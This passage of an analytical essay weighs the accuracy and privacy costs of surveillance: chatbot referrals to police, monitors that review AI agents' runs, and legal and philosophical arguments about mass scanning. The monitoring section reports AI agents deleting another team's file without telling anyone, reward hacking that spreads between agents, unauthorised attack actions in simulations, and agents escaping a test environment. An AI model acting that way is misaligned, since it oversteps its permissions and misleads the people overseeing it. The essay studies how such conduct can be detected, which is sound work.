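The harm of a police visit also depends on whether it is a quiet conversation on the doorstep or an armed raid, and the company that makes the referral doesn't control which one happens. The company also can't always be sure who wrote the messages because, as with abuse images, someone else may have been using the account.

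### Privacy and the case for earlier referral

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that the police should need a warrant to obtain people's conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's policy on government data requests is largely consistent with this position when the police make the request. It requires American authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent before OpenAI discloses content, except in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). When OpenAI makes a referral, its staff decide that there is a danger, and no judge reviews their decision beforehand. If the criteria for referral become looser, the police will more often receive conversations under this exception instead of through a warrant.

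People also tell chatbots things that few would put in an email. One OpenAI reviewer felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center. If users come to expect police visits, some will stop describing violent thoughts, including people who would never act on them and might have taken ChatGPT's advice to seek help. People planning violence may also become more careful, which would lower the detection rate.

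Others think the companies do too little. In December a coalition of American prosecutors urged them to expand their safeguards against people using chatbots to plan gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the Canadian government to make AI companies accountable by changing the criminal law, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports.

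There is a good argument for making referrals earlier. By the time a user names a target and a date, the police may have only hours to act, and some attackers never name either. An earlier referral will more often be wrong, but it also leaves time for a gentler response. If a visit from a mental health worker did 50 units of harm instead of 500 and was equally effective, the break-even precision in the example would fall from 4.8% to 0.5%. The argument is much weaker if every referral goes to armed police.

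Some measures may not need the police. OpenAI already alerts parents in some cases when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it said it would let adults choose a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user may need support. If such alerts could prevent some of the same violence, the necessity step of proportionality would favour trying them first, at least where the danger is not immediate. An alert could also backfire, for instance if it goes to the intended victim.

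Lawsuits may change the threshold for referral more than any of these arguments. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports that 30 new suits concern Tumbler Ridge. If courts make companies pay for the attacks they fail to report but not for the harmless people they report, companies will have a reason to refer almost any doubtful conversation, as American banks say they do with suspicious transactions.

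British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). If those documents show how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without telling the police, the commissioner could begin to judge whether the old threshold was unreasonable at the time or only seems so in hindsight.

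## Monitors that check the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in a series of steps, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. AI companies use models to review what agents do, and send doubtful cases to people. Each scan usually covers a whole *run*, which is an agent's complete attempt at a task. An alert is correct if the agent did something it should not have done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

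An alert about an AI agent's work is easier to check than one about a chatbot user's threat, because reviewers can usually see what the agent did. Researchers can also produce bad runs on purpose to test a monitor. But bad runs probably make up a much larger share of these tests than of ordinary work, which makes the monitor's precision look much higher than it would be in use.

### Tests in which half the runs are bad

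*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell in advance that an agent's run will turn unethical. The researchers had a model write pairs of short runs in five areas, including academia, law and computer security. In one run of each pair, the agent does the task honestly. In the other, it works towards a hidden unethical aim, such as rigging PhD admissions. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict what follows.

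The main score is F1, which combines precision and the detection rate and has a maximum of 1. Because half the runs are bad, a monitor that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in every area, presumably by flagging everything, and beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.613. If only 8% of runs were bad, flagging everything would give a precision of 8%.

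The researchers therefore also calculated precision at a base rate of 8%.

| Monitor | Bad runs missed | Precision at an 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 52.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning version | 44.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |

The researchers required a model to miss at most 25% of bad runs and have a precision of at least 70%, standards they called lenient. No model met both, although Qwen3-30B came close. Newer models may do better, since even GPT-5.4 is now several releases old. People had an average F1 score of 0.907, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4, but the researchers had removed annotators who scored below 0.3.

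The 8% base rate is a stand-in, taken from roughly the share of chatbot queries that are malicious, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may misbehave at a different rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, Gemma3-27B's precision would fall from 35% to 0.6%.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, half of them bad. The share of bad examples that a model missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed fewer bad examples tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation was moderate (−0.54), and some models were worse than others on both measures.

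The detection rate also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Monitors caught open breaches of safety rules more easily than answers swayed by a misleading hint. One model, after extra training on insecure code, caught all the insecure code in the test but missed 86% of the attempts to game a coding task. A company worried about one kind of misbehaviour should therefore not rely on a detection rate averaged across all kinds.

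### The same monitor at lower base rates

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors on 108 bad runs and 108 clean ones, which a model had written using patterns from security incidents. The best monitor flagged 103 of the bad runs (a detection rate of 95.4%) and six of the clean ones (a false positive rate of 5.6%), so 94% of its alerts were right. Felicia and colleagues calculate that at a base rate of 8.1% bad runs, about 60% of its alerts would be right.

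The 8.1% is the share of bad runs in a larger collection that they built, so they chose the rate rather than measured it. They call it conservative because published failure rates for agents are higher, but several of those rates come from tests designed to provoke failures. It is close to the 8% in *PreAct-Bench* by coincidence. The next table applies the same error rates to a million runs at lower base rates.

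| Share of runs that are bad | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 77,300 | 51,500 | 60% |
| 1% | 9,540 | 55,400 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 954 | 55,900 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 56,000 | 0.2% |

For half the alerts in the last row to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. A test with 108 clean runs is far too small to measure a rate that low. Even the measured rate of 5.6% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6% to 11.6%. At the 8.1% base rate, that interval corresponds to a precision of 76% down to 42%.

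Longer runs would probably raise more false alerts too. The runs in *StepShield* average about 13 steps, and the monitor checks each step. If its errors were independent from step to step, it would wrongly flag about 36% of harmless 100-step runs. With the same detection rate, precision at the 8.1% base rate would then fall to 19%.

In tests by Felicia and colleagues, a monitor that looks for 847 fixed patterns flagged 86% of the bad runs, but also 78% of the clean ones. At a base rate of 8.1%, its precision would be 8.9%, so an alert barely raises the probability that a run is bad. They also measured when the alerts came, and this monitor's came on average five steps before the agent had done anything wrong. If an alert counts only at the first bad step or within the next three, this monitor's detection rate falls from 86% to about 20%, while the best monitor's falls from 95% to about 85%.

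### Base rates that vary by model

A company that knows a monitor's error rates still needs to know how often its agents misbehave, which varies widely between models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios for each model. The rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The table applies the error rates of the best monitor in *StepShield* to six of the models.

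| Agent | Runs with cheating | Alerts per 1,000 runs | Precision | Bad runs missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 63 | 12% | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 93 | 42% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 128 | 60% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 223 | 80% | 8.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 513 | 95% | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 620 | 97% | 29 |

The monitor's precision is highest for the agent that cheats most. If a company switched from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra, the monitor's precision would fall from 97% to 12%, even though the new agent would cheat far less and the monitor would miss far fewer cases. Precision is therefore a poor way to compare the safety of two companies' agents.

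These rates come from scenarios that give agents an opportunity to cheat, so they are probably higher than the rates in everyday work. Cheating also differs from the data theft and sabotage in *StepShield*, and the monitor might be worse at detecting it. The average can hide differences between tasks, since an agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%.

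A new release can abruptly change the base rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised attack actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A company also can't guess the rate from a model's capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend by capability.

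### Cheating that spreads

The base rate can also change while agents are working, because they copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, but agents could report the fault. Over 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, cheating spread readily from agent to agent. Only 4% of agents cheated when they saw only honest work by their teammates, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never cheated.

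In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. With the error rates from *StepShield*, 93% of alerts about agents with a cheating neighbour would be right, compared with 26% of alerts about the rest. Reviewers who confirm one case should therefore look next at the agents that could see it.

Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents later shown these cheats also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled as rejected. A monitor can therefore confirm many bad runs but prevent less harm than that count suggests.

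Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the percentages will not apply to ordinary work. But the results are good evidence that bad runs come in clusters, which matters to anyone who checks a sample. Suppose a company has 100 teams of 100 agents, each agent does one run, and 1% of the 10,000 runs are bad. An auditor who picks 300 runs at random has about a 5% chance of finding no bad ones, however they are distributed. An auditor who picks three teams at random and reads all their runs has about the same chance of finding none if the bad runs are scattered, but a 97% chance if they are all in one team.

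### What finding nothing proves

Suppose reviewers fully check *n* runs and find nothing wrong. If the true share of bad runs is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* is about 3 and the limit is

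*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a sample of runs contains no bad ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of bad runs is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. For a company whose agents do a million runs a month, that would be 300 bad runs.

A less thorough check proves less. If it finds only a fraction *d* of bad runs, the share of runs in which it finds something is *dp*, and the limit becomes

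*p* ≈ 3/(*dn*)

When people review every alert, *d* is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags and the reviewers then recognise as bad. With a detection rate of 95.4%, the limit after 10,000 runs hardly changes, at 3.1 in 10,000. With gpt-oss-120B's 38% detection rate in *PreAct-Bench*, it is 7.9 in 10,000. If the monitor can't detect a certain kind of misbehaviour, *d* is zero, and clean runs can't limit the estimate of how often it happens, however many there are.

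The limit also applies only to the kind of work the reviewers checked. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which puts the upper limit at about 3.6%. In Gray Swan's scenarios, which are different, the same model cheated in 4.1% of runs. On a second problem in Vaid's networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.1%, but the share of cheats had reached 30% on the first problem. The rule also assumes the agents are independent, but they belonged to only 12 networks and could see their neighbours' work.

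The same rule applies to false alarms. GPT-5.4 had 100% precision in *PreAct-Bench*, so it raised no false alarms. But the test contained at most 1,000 harmless runs, so the model's true false positive rate could be 0.3%. With that rate and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its precision would be about 2%. To show that a monitor's false positive rate is below 1 in 10,500, a company would need about 31,500 harmless runs without a false alarm.

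### Checking runs that raised no alert

As with message scanning, reading only the alerts can't show what the monitor missed. NIST, the American standards institute, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported in its analysis of agent tests, but warned that its tool might have missed others. AISI went further and tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The resulting estimate of misses is probably too low, because cheating that is hard for people to notice may also be hard for a monitor to detect. AISI sensibly treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

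Another method is to build tasks with known opportunities to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) argues that human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable, and uses tasks in which software can detect whether an agent used one of these opportunities. A company could compare a monitor's verdicts with those results, but it would learn only about the kinds of cheating that the designers had thought of.

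To estimate how many bad runs a monitor misses in real work, a company has to carefully read a random sample of the runs that raised no alert. Suppose its agents do 100,000 runs, the monitor flags 6,000 and reviewers confirm 900 of those as bad. The precision is 15%, but the detection rate is still unknown. The reviewers then read 1,000 of the 94,000 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find five bad ones. This suggests the monitor missed about 470 bad runs and has a detection rate of about 66%. Because the sample contained only five bad runs, the 95% interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 45% to 85%. If the reviewers had found none, the rule of three would put the misses at no more than about 280 and the detection rate at 76% or higher.

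Reviewers have to sample runs at random, because if they pick runs that look odd, they will find a higher share of bad runs than is typical. They can still read extra runs that scored just below the threshold, as long as they give those runs less weight in the estimate.

As with abuse images, randomly sampling unflagged runs works badly when bad runs are very rare. If a monitor detects 95.4% of bad runs, about one unflagged run in 2,000 is bad at a base rate of 1%, but only about one in 200,000 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. At the lower rate, planting known bad runs is the only practical way to measure how many the monitor misses, because random samples can only rule out a large number of misses.

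### What is intrusive about checking an agent

When agents do a company's own work, the main burden is the time that review takes. At a base rate of 1 bad run in 10,000, the best monitor in *StepShield* would raise about 56,000 alerts per million runs. If each alert took ten minutes to review, a company with a million runs a month would need about 58 full-time reviewers to find 95 bad runs. If every flagged agent had to wait an hour for a reviewer, harmless runs would be delayed by a total of about 56,000 hours. The company could reduce this delay by pausing flagged agents only before steps that can't be undone, and reviewing the other alerts later.

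Agents that work for customers also raise a privacy problem. Their runs may contain a customer's emails, medical letters or unpublished code, and a reviewer who checks the agent has to read some of this. The customer did nothing to cause the alert and may never learn of it. Random sampling makes the problem worse in one respect, because reviewers then read runs that nobody had reason to suspect. The company could instead sample runs from its own staff or from customers who agree, but the base rate and the monitor's errors may differ in those runs. Hiding names and other personal details would help, provided reviewers could still see what the agent did.

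The agent might also have interests of its own, although there is no agreement that any current AI system does. If some do, having their work read seems unlikely to harm them much. A company's response to a wrong alert, such as retraining or deleting the model, could matter more. Training a model on wrong alerts would also penalise it for good behaviour, which is a practical reason for caution.

### One catastrophic miss

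A defender of such monitoring could accept all this and still argue that a precision of 0.2% is enough, because a single missed case might be a catastrophe. Suppose reading an alert costs $20 and a catastrophe would cost $1 billion. By the break-even formula, reading alerts is worthwhile if more than about one in 50 million would let the company prevent a catastrophe. The concern is reasonable, since serious incidents have already happened. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

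Most bad runs do far less harm than a catastrophe would. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A model rated the harm as negligible in 41% of them and severe in 3.4%. Severe means irreversible or critical harm, which can still be far below $1 billion. The reports are unverified, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures. Nobody knows how many runs the reports came from, so they can't be used to calculate a base rate.

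The value of reading an alert depends on the share of bad runs that would be catastrophic. If that share is one in a million and reviewers would stop half of the catastrophic runs, reading an alert at 0.2% precision is worth about $1 on average, far less than the $20 it costs. If the share is one in 10,000, reading the alert is worth about $100. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, so the argument shows only that very low precision could be acceptable.

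The argument for lowering the threshold to avoid a catastrophic miss also assumes that reviewers can read every alert. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of bad runs and raises 1,000 alerts a day, which is as many as the reviewers can read. The company then lowers the threshold, so the monitor detects 99% of bad runs but raises 5,000 alerts a day. If the reviewers read a random fifth of the alerts, they see about 20% of the bad runs instead of 90%. Alert fatigue could reduce this further. A company that fears a catastrophic miss therefore has reason to hire more reviewers or rank the alerts, rather than only lower the threshold.

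Reading an alert the next morning is too late if the agent has already deleted the database. Where the worst outcomes are irreversible, a milder measure, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes shared data or sends anything outside the company, may prevent more harm. Such a rule covers every run, including those the monitor would miss, and doesn't require anyone to read the rest of the agent's work. The argument from catastrophe is strongest for brief pauses before the few actions that could do great damage, because a false alarm delays the agent by only a few minutes and a correct alert comes early enough to prevent the damage.

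## Whether people who are scanned but never flagged count

More than 99.9% of the faces that the Met's cameras scanned in 2024–25 raised no alert, and the software deleted their data at once. If those scans harmed nobody, the police need to justify only what happened after the alerts, ten of which were false, but if each scan was a small intrusion, they must also justify three million intrusions. The same question applies to the payments company's 998,910 unflagged customers and, on a far larger scale, to chatbot users.

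### Posner's argument

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, gave a well-known defence of the first view in December 2005, just after Americans learned that the NSA was monitoring some of their communications without court orders. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), he argued that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not sentient and so nobody learns anything when it sifts a message. He added that sifting protects privacy by keeping most private data away from intelligence officers.

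Posner thought that even for messages the computer picks out, the only good reason to stop officers from reading them was the fear that officials would use them to blackmail or intimidate political enemies. He considered that danger remote because the American government leaks too much to keep such a scandal secret. He also said the government was entitled to the data only to protect national security.

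Under the full argument, what matters is how many people's data officials misuse. A more cautious version includes everyone whose data a person reads, but the total number of scans is irrelevant under both versions.

The evidence only partly supports Posner's premise about leaks. The secret court ruling that allowed the bulk collection of phone records in 2006 did come out, as he expected, but the public didn't learn of it until 2013, and seven years is a long time to rely on a leak.

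The premise about sentience has attracted more criticism. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, argues that a machine breaches privacy just as a person would if it understands what it analyses, and that if it doesn't, a person has to complete the analysis and breaches privacy by doing so. The second half of the argument works for flagged records, but nobody completes the analysis of a record that the machine discards. For people whom the system never flags, the argument therefore depends on whether the machine understands. A program that compares hashes understands nothing about a picture, but a reasoning model that checks conversations for planned violence can summarise what someone wrote and guess why. Being scanned by "only a machine" is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2005.

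The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, thinks intelligence is the wrong test of whether something invades privacy. A more intelligent eavesdropper matters because it can flag or retain more information about us, and subtler information. This approach seems better because it focuses on what happens to the data. It also leaves Posner with a decent case when a system flags and keeps nothing.

Even then, his argument sets no limit on scale. In *Peeping HALs*, the law professor Ryan Calo points out that telephone surveillance once needed one listener per call, whereas a computer with voice recognition can monitor thousands. Müller gives the example of the East German secret police, who steamed letters open by hand. They checked all the mail arriving from the West but could not check all the mail going out. The cost of human readers used to limit how many people a state could watch. If scanning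 one more person does no harm, there is no moral reason to set a new limit.

### Stored records and later searches

Posner's argument is much weaker when the operator keeps what it scans. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, Schneier quotes an American military definition that counts electronic data as "collected" only after processing has made it intelligible. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, compared the NSA's stored data to a library in which officials open very few of the books. Schneier replies that, by this logic, a friend with thousands of books at home has collected only the ones he has read.

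Storage matters because it allows more searches. Suppose a system checks a harmless person's record once and then deletes it, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing it to an analyst by mistake. If the agency instead keeps the record for five years and searches it daily with the same chance of error, the risk rises to about 1.8%, roughly 1,800 times as high, assuming the errors are independent. The person faces this higher risk even if nobody has read the record yet.

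Later searches of stored data may also have different aims. Posner's limit on the purpose of searches is a promise about how officials will behave, and immediate deletion makes that promise unnecessary. An operator that stores data should therefore count the records it holds and the searches it runs on them, as well as the records its staff read. ChatGPT normally keeps past conversations so that users can return to them, so OpenAI can't cite immediate deletion in its defence, as London's police can.

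### People who know they are watched

A scan that no person sees can still do harm if people change their behaviour because of it. Lawyers call this a *chilling effect* when the scan discourages people from doing something they are entitled to do, such as reading about terrorism or attending a protest.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security monitors on social media, including al-Qaeda and dirty bombs. Views had risen to about 3 million a month just before Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Within two months they fell to about 2.2 million, a drop of roughly a quarter, and more than a year later they were still below 2.5 million.

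Everyone could hear the news at the same time, so there was no unexposed group of readers. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have increased interest in terrorism just before the disclosures. That could explain some of the fall in views, though it explains less convincingly why they stayed low. The figures count page views, so they can't show how many people stopped reading or whether those people found the same information elsewhere.

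Surveys and experiments have different weaknesses. The writers' organisation PEN surveyed about 520 American writers in late 2013, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Worried writers may have been more likely to reply. In a 2016 experiment with 255 people, the communications researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them about government monitoring and then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to express a view they thought was unpopular, mainly if they considered the monitoring justified. She measured what people said they would do, which can differ from their actual behaviour.

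Together these studies make it likely that some chilling occurs, but none gives a rate we could apply to London's cameras or to chatbots. Chatbots might have a stronger effect. Calo argues that interfaces that resemble a person can discourage curiosity and change what people search for or say, because merely believing that someone is present affects us.

Chilling effects are a serious problem for the claim that unread scans do no harm, but they don't make total scans the right denominator. They depend on whether people believe they are being watched, so a secret programme that scans everyone has no chilling effect until it leaks, and a sign announcing cameras that don't work could affect everyone who reads it. The relevant count is the number of people who give up something worthwhile because they think they are being watched.

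That count also affects how the benefits are weighed. According to Page, the Met's policy gives deterring crime as one purpose of live facial recognition. Deterrence depends on the same belief as chilling, so a force that counts offenders who stay away as a benefit should also count innocent people who stay away as a harm. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch has avoided protests and public events where the police used the cameras. One campaigner's behaviour is weak evidence of how common this is. But Holgate and Farbey record that the Met did not dispute her status as a victim in her human rights claim, which did not depend on any false alert about her.

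### An intrusion that grows by stages

European human rights law rejects Posner's starting point. The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), about Britain's bulk interception of communications. The British government argued that interception could meaningfully interfere with privacy only when the agencies selected a communication for examination. The court instead described the interference as increasing at each of four stages. The last column of the table below adds the count that would measure each stage.

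| Stage | What happens | Matching count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agency intercepts communications and initially keeps them | people whose communications it intercepts |
| 2 | Software searches them, for example for an email address | communications that match |
| 3 | Analysts examine the matches | communications that analysts read |
| 4 | The agency keeps, uses or shares the results | people named in the results |

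Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, applies at every stage of bulk interception. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that intercepting a communication and immediately discarding it is not "a particularly significant interference". But storing the data is itself an interference, even if the data is in code that can be understood only with a computer. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines what someone wrote.

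The court still allowed bulk interception, which it thought states could reasonably choose as a way to find unknown threats. But it required them to assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, with independent authorisation at the start and independent review afterwards. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the judgment for no longer treating access to stored data as "a separate and further interference". Assessing every stage answers some of that criticism, but a single interference that gradually grows may be easier to justify as a whole than two that each need their own justification.

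English courts also hold that scanning someone's face interferes with their rights even if the data is deleted almost immediately. Holgate and Farbey summarise the first judgment in the *Bridges* case, which held in 2019 that merely photographing someone in a public place would not interfere with Article 8 rights but that facial recognition does, because the software extracts biometric data unique to the person and compares it with a watchlist. Prompt deletion only reduces the interference.

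On the stage-by-stage view, the number of people at every stage matters, but each person counts for least at the early stages. The European court did not say how much less. Someone who thinks reading one person's messages is as bad as scanning a thousand people's will judge a system quite differently from someone who thinks it is as bad as scanning a billion people's, and both could accept the court's ruling.

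### The refusal to multiply

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that South Wales Police had used facial recognition on him in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and outside an arena in 2018. His lawyer argued that the judges should weigh the effect on everyone who had been there, not just on Bridges. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) gives two reasons for rejecting this argument.

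The first is narrow because Bridges had complained about how two specific operations affected him. The judges accepted that it may be right to consider everyone affected when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a law.

The judges' second reason applies more widely. They held that the effect on every other passer-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and that such a slight effect does not gain weight because other people also experience it. "It is not a question of simple multiplication", they wrote, because proportionality calls for judgement and not mathematics. On this reasoning, the court weighs the effect on the one person who brings the case, however many others were scanned.

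Numbers can still be relevant to proportionality even though no formula can settle it. The lower court had counted the benefits to the whole community, including two arrests at the first operation and, at the second, the discovery of a man who had made a bomb threat there the year before. If judges compare the benefits to everybody with the effect on one person whom the police never spoke to, they will find almost any deployment proportionate. Someone challenging a policy could use the judges' first reason to ask for a fuller count. The 2026 London case challenged a policy but not its proportionality, so it did not test this argument.

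Multiplying a small harm by the number of people scanned might not change the result. Suppose being scanned is as bad as losing one second of your time. The Met's 3.1 million scans then add up to about 36 days, or 55 minutes for each arrest, which seems modest. If a scan is as bad as losing a minute, the loss is about 55 hours for each arrest. The loss is much larger for chatbots because so few scans lead to a useful result. With a billion users and 200 referrals to the police in a quarter, even one second per user comes to 58 days for each referral. These values are invented, and some people would say that privacy can't be measured in seconds. But they show that counting every scan doesn't automatically rule out mass scanning, and that the number of scans per useful result matters more than the total.

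### Harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard argument against ignoring tiny harms in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim strapped to a machine. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

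In Parfit's example, each torturer could claim that his own effect on any victim was negligible. Parfit thinks they all act wrongly, because we should ask what a set of acts does together as well as what each act does alone. His view challenges the idea that a negligible impact can never become weightier.

However, the comparison with *Bridges* is imperfect, because each of Parfit's victims suffers a thousand tiny harms, whereas most of London's scans fell on different people or on the same person a few times. Parfit's example is therefore a better argument for adding up the scans of one person than for adding up one scan each of three million people. Someone in London might pass police cameras twice a month, while a bank screens all her payments, an email company checks her pictures and an AI company scans her conversations with a chatbot. Each operator could truthfully report a negligible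 effect. Parfit's example supports using the total number of scans per person across all these systems as the denominator, but nobody publishes that figure.

Macnish (2015), in *An Eye for an Eye*, treats the total surveillance in George Orwell's *1984* as clearly disproportionate. A society could come close to it through systems that each pass a proportionality test on their own. People would lose things such as the ability to go about their lives without anyone keeping track, and it is hard to attribute that loss to any one scan.

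Philosophers separately dispute whether harms to different people add up, which they call the problem of *aggregation*. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers are annoyed. If he is right, no number of deleted scans could outweigh saving one person from a serious assault.

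Macnish discusses a similar question about which benefits count. If all of them did, a war that entertained enough people could be worth a limited number of deaths. He follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who avoids this conclusion by counting only benefits that belong to the war's just cause. Under the same rule, finding shoplifters would not help justify a monitoring system introduced to catch terrorists. *The teleological account of proportional surveillance* describes some difficulties with restricting benefits in this way. Macnish also thinks the benefits must exceed the harms by a significant margin, so a close result would count against the monitoring.

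Some philosophers take the intermediate position that smaller harms add up only if each is serious enough to compare with the harm on the other side. A wrongful arrest might qualify when the alternative is an assault, but a deleted scan would not. The denominator that matters would then be the number of people seriously harmed, which includes the wrongly arrested but leaves out nearly everyone scanned.

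All such comparisons depend on how we describe the benefit. A camera that prevents one stabbing saves one person from a terrible injury. Before anyone knows who that person is, the camera gives millions of people a very slightly lower risk of being stabbed. On the first description, we are weighing a serious harm against trivial ones, and the scans don't count. On the second, both sides consist of trivial effects on the same large population, so it seems fair to add up both or neither. Scanlon's example doesn't help us choose between these descriptions, because we already know who is in the transmitter room.

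### Innocent people and suspects

The argument so far has judged intrusions on privacy only by their effects. Many people think it also matters whether the person did something to invite the attention. Philosophers call someone *liable* to a harm if, because of their own actions, the harm would not wrong them. Police who listen to a gang leader's calls may harm him more than a camera harms a passer-by, but the gang leader has less reason to complain.

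Surveillance can be disproportionate even when its targets are liable to it. Macnish describes how Poole Borough Council in England spent two weeks in 2008 following a family and noting which lights were on in their house, because it suspected them of lying about their address to get a school place. Macnish says the same surveillance would almost certainly have been proportionate if the council had reasonably suspected them of planning a major act of terrorism.

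Macnish counts only harms to the liable person under surveillance as relevant to proportionality. This makes suspects the relevant group, and people scanned without suspicion would need protection from some other principle. Kira Vrist Rønn and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen take almost the opposite view. Drawing on Jeff McMahan's work on the ethics of war, they argue that intruding on people who are not implicated in any threat is morally worse, so it needs a stronger justification. On this view the decisive count is the number of innocent people scanned, which under mass surveillance is nearly the total.

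Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen also distinguish intended intrusions from side effects. Police who bug a suspect's flat may overhear his visitors without intending to. Mass surveillance intrudes on innocent people deliberately, so the authors think it should meet a stricter standard than being the lesser evil. They doubt that large interception programmes run by the NSA and GCHQ met that standard, but they do not say that no mass programme could.

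Their point about intention fits some systems better than others. Police who scan a crowd for wanted people gain nothing from the faces of everyone else. Posner, by contrast, wanted the government to collect information from innocent people, such as the unwitting neighbours of terrorists, because they might know something useful. Using people as sources is much more clearly an intended intrusion. The stricter standard is therefore easier to apply to bulk communications data than to a camera that deletes unmatched faces.

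Liability also affects how to count false alerts, because an alert does not make someone liable. The philosopher Christopher Nathan holds that people can become liable by giving the police good reason to think they are a threat, even if they are not. His example is an artist who dresses as a bank robber and walks out of a bank with a bag of her own money. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen object that this view would also make a researcher liable for visiting extremist websites to study how to prevent radicalisation. On McMahan's view, which they prefer, the researcher is not liable because she has no part in any threat.

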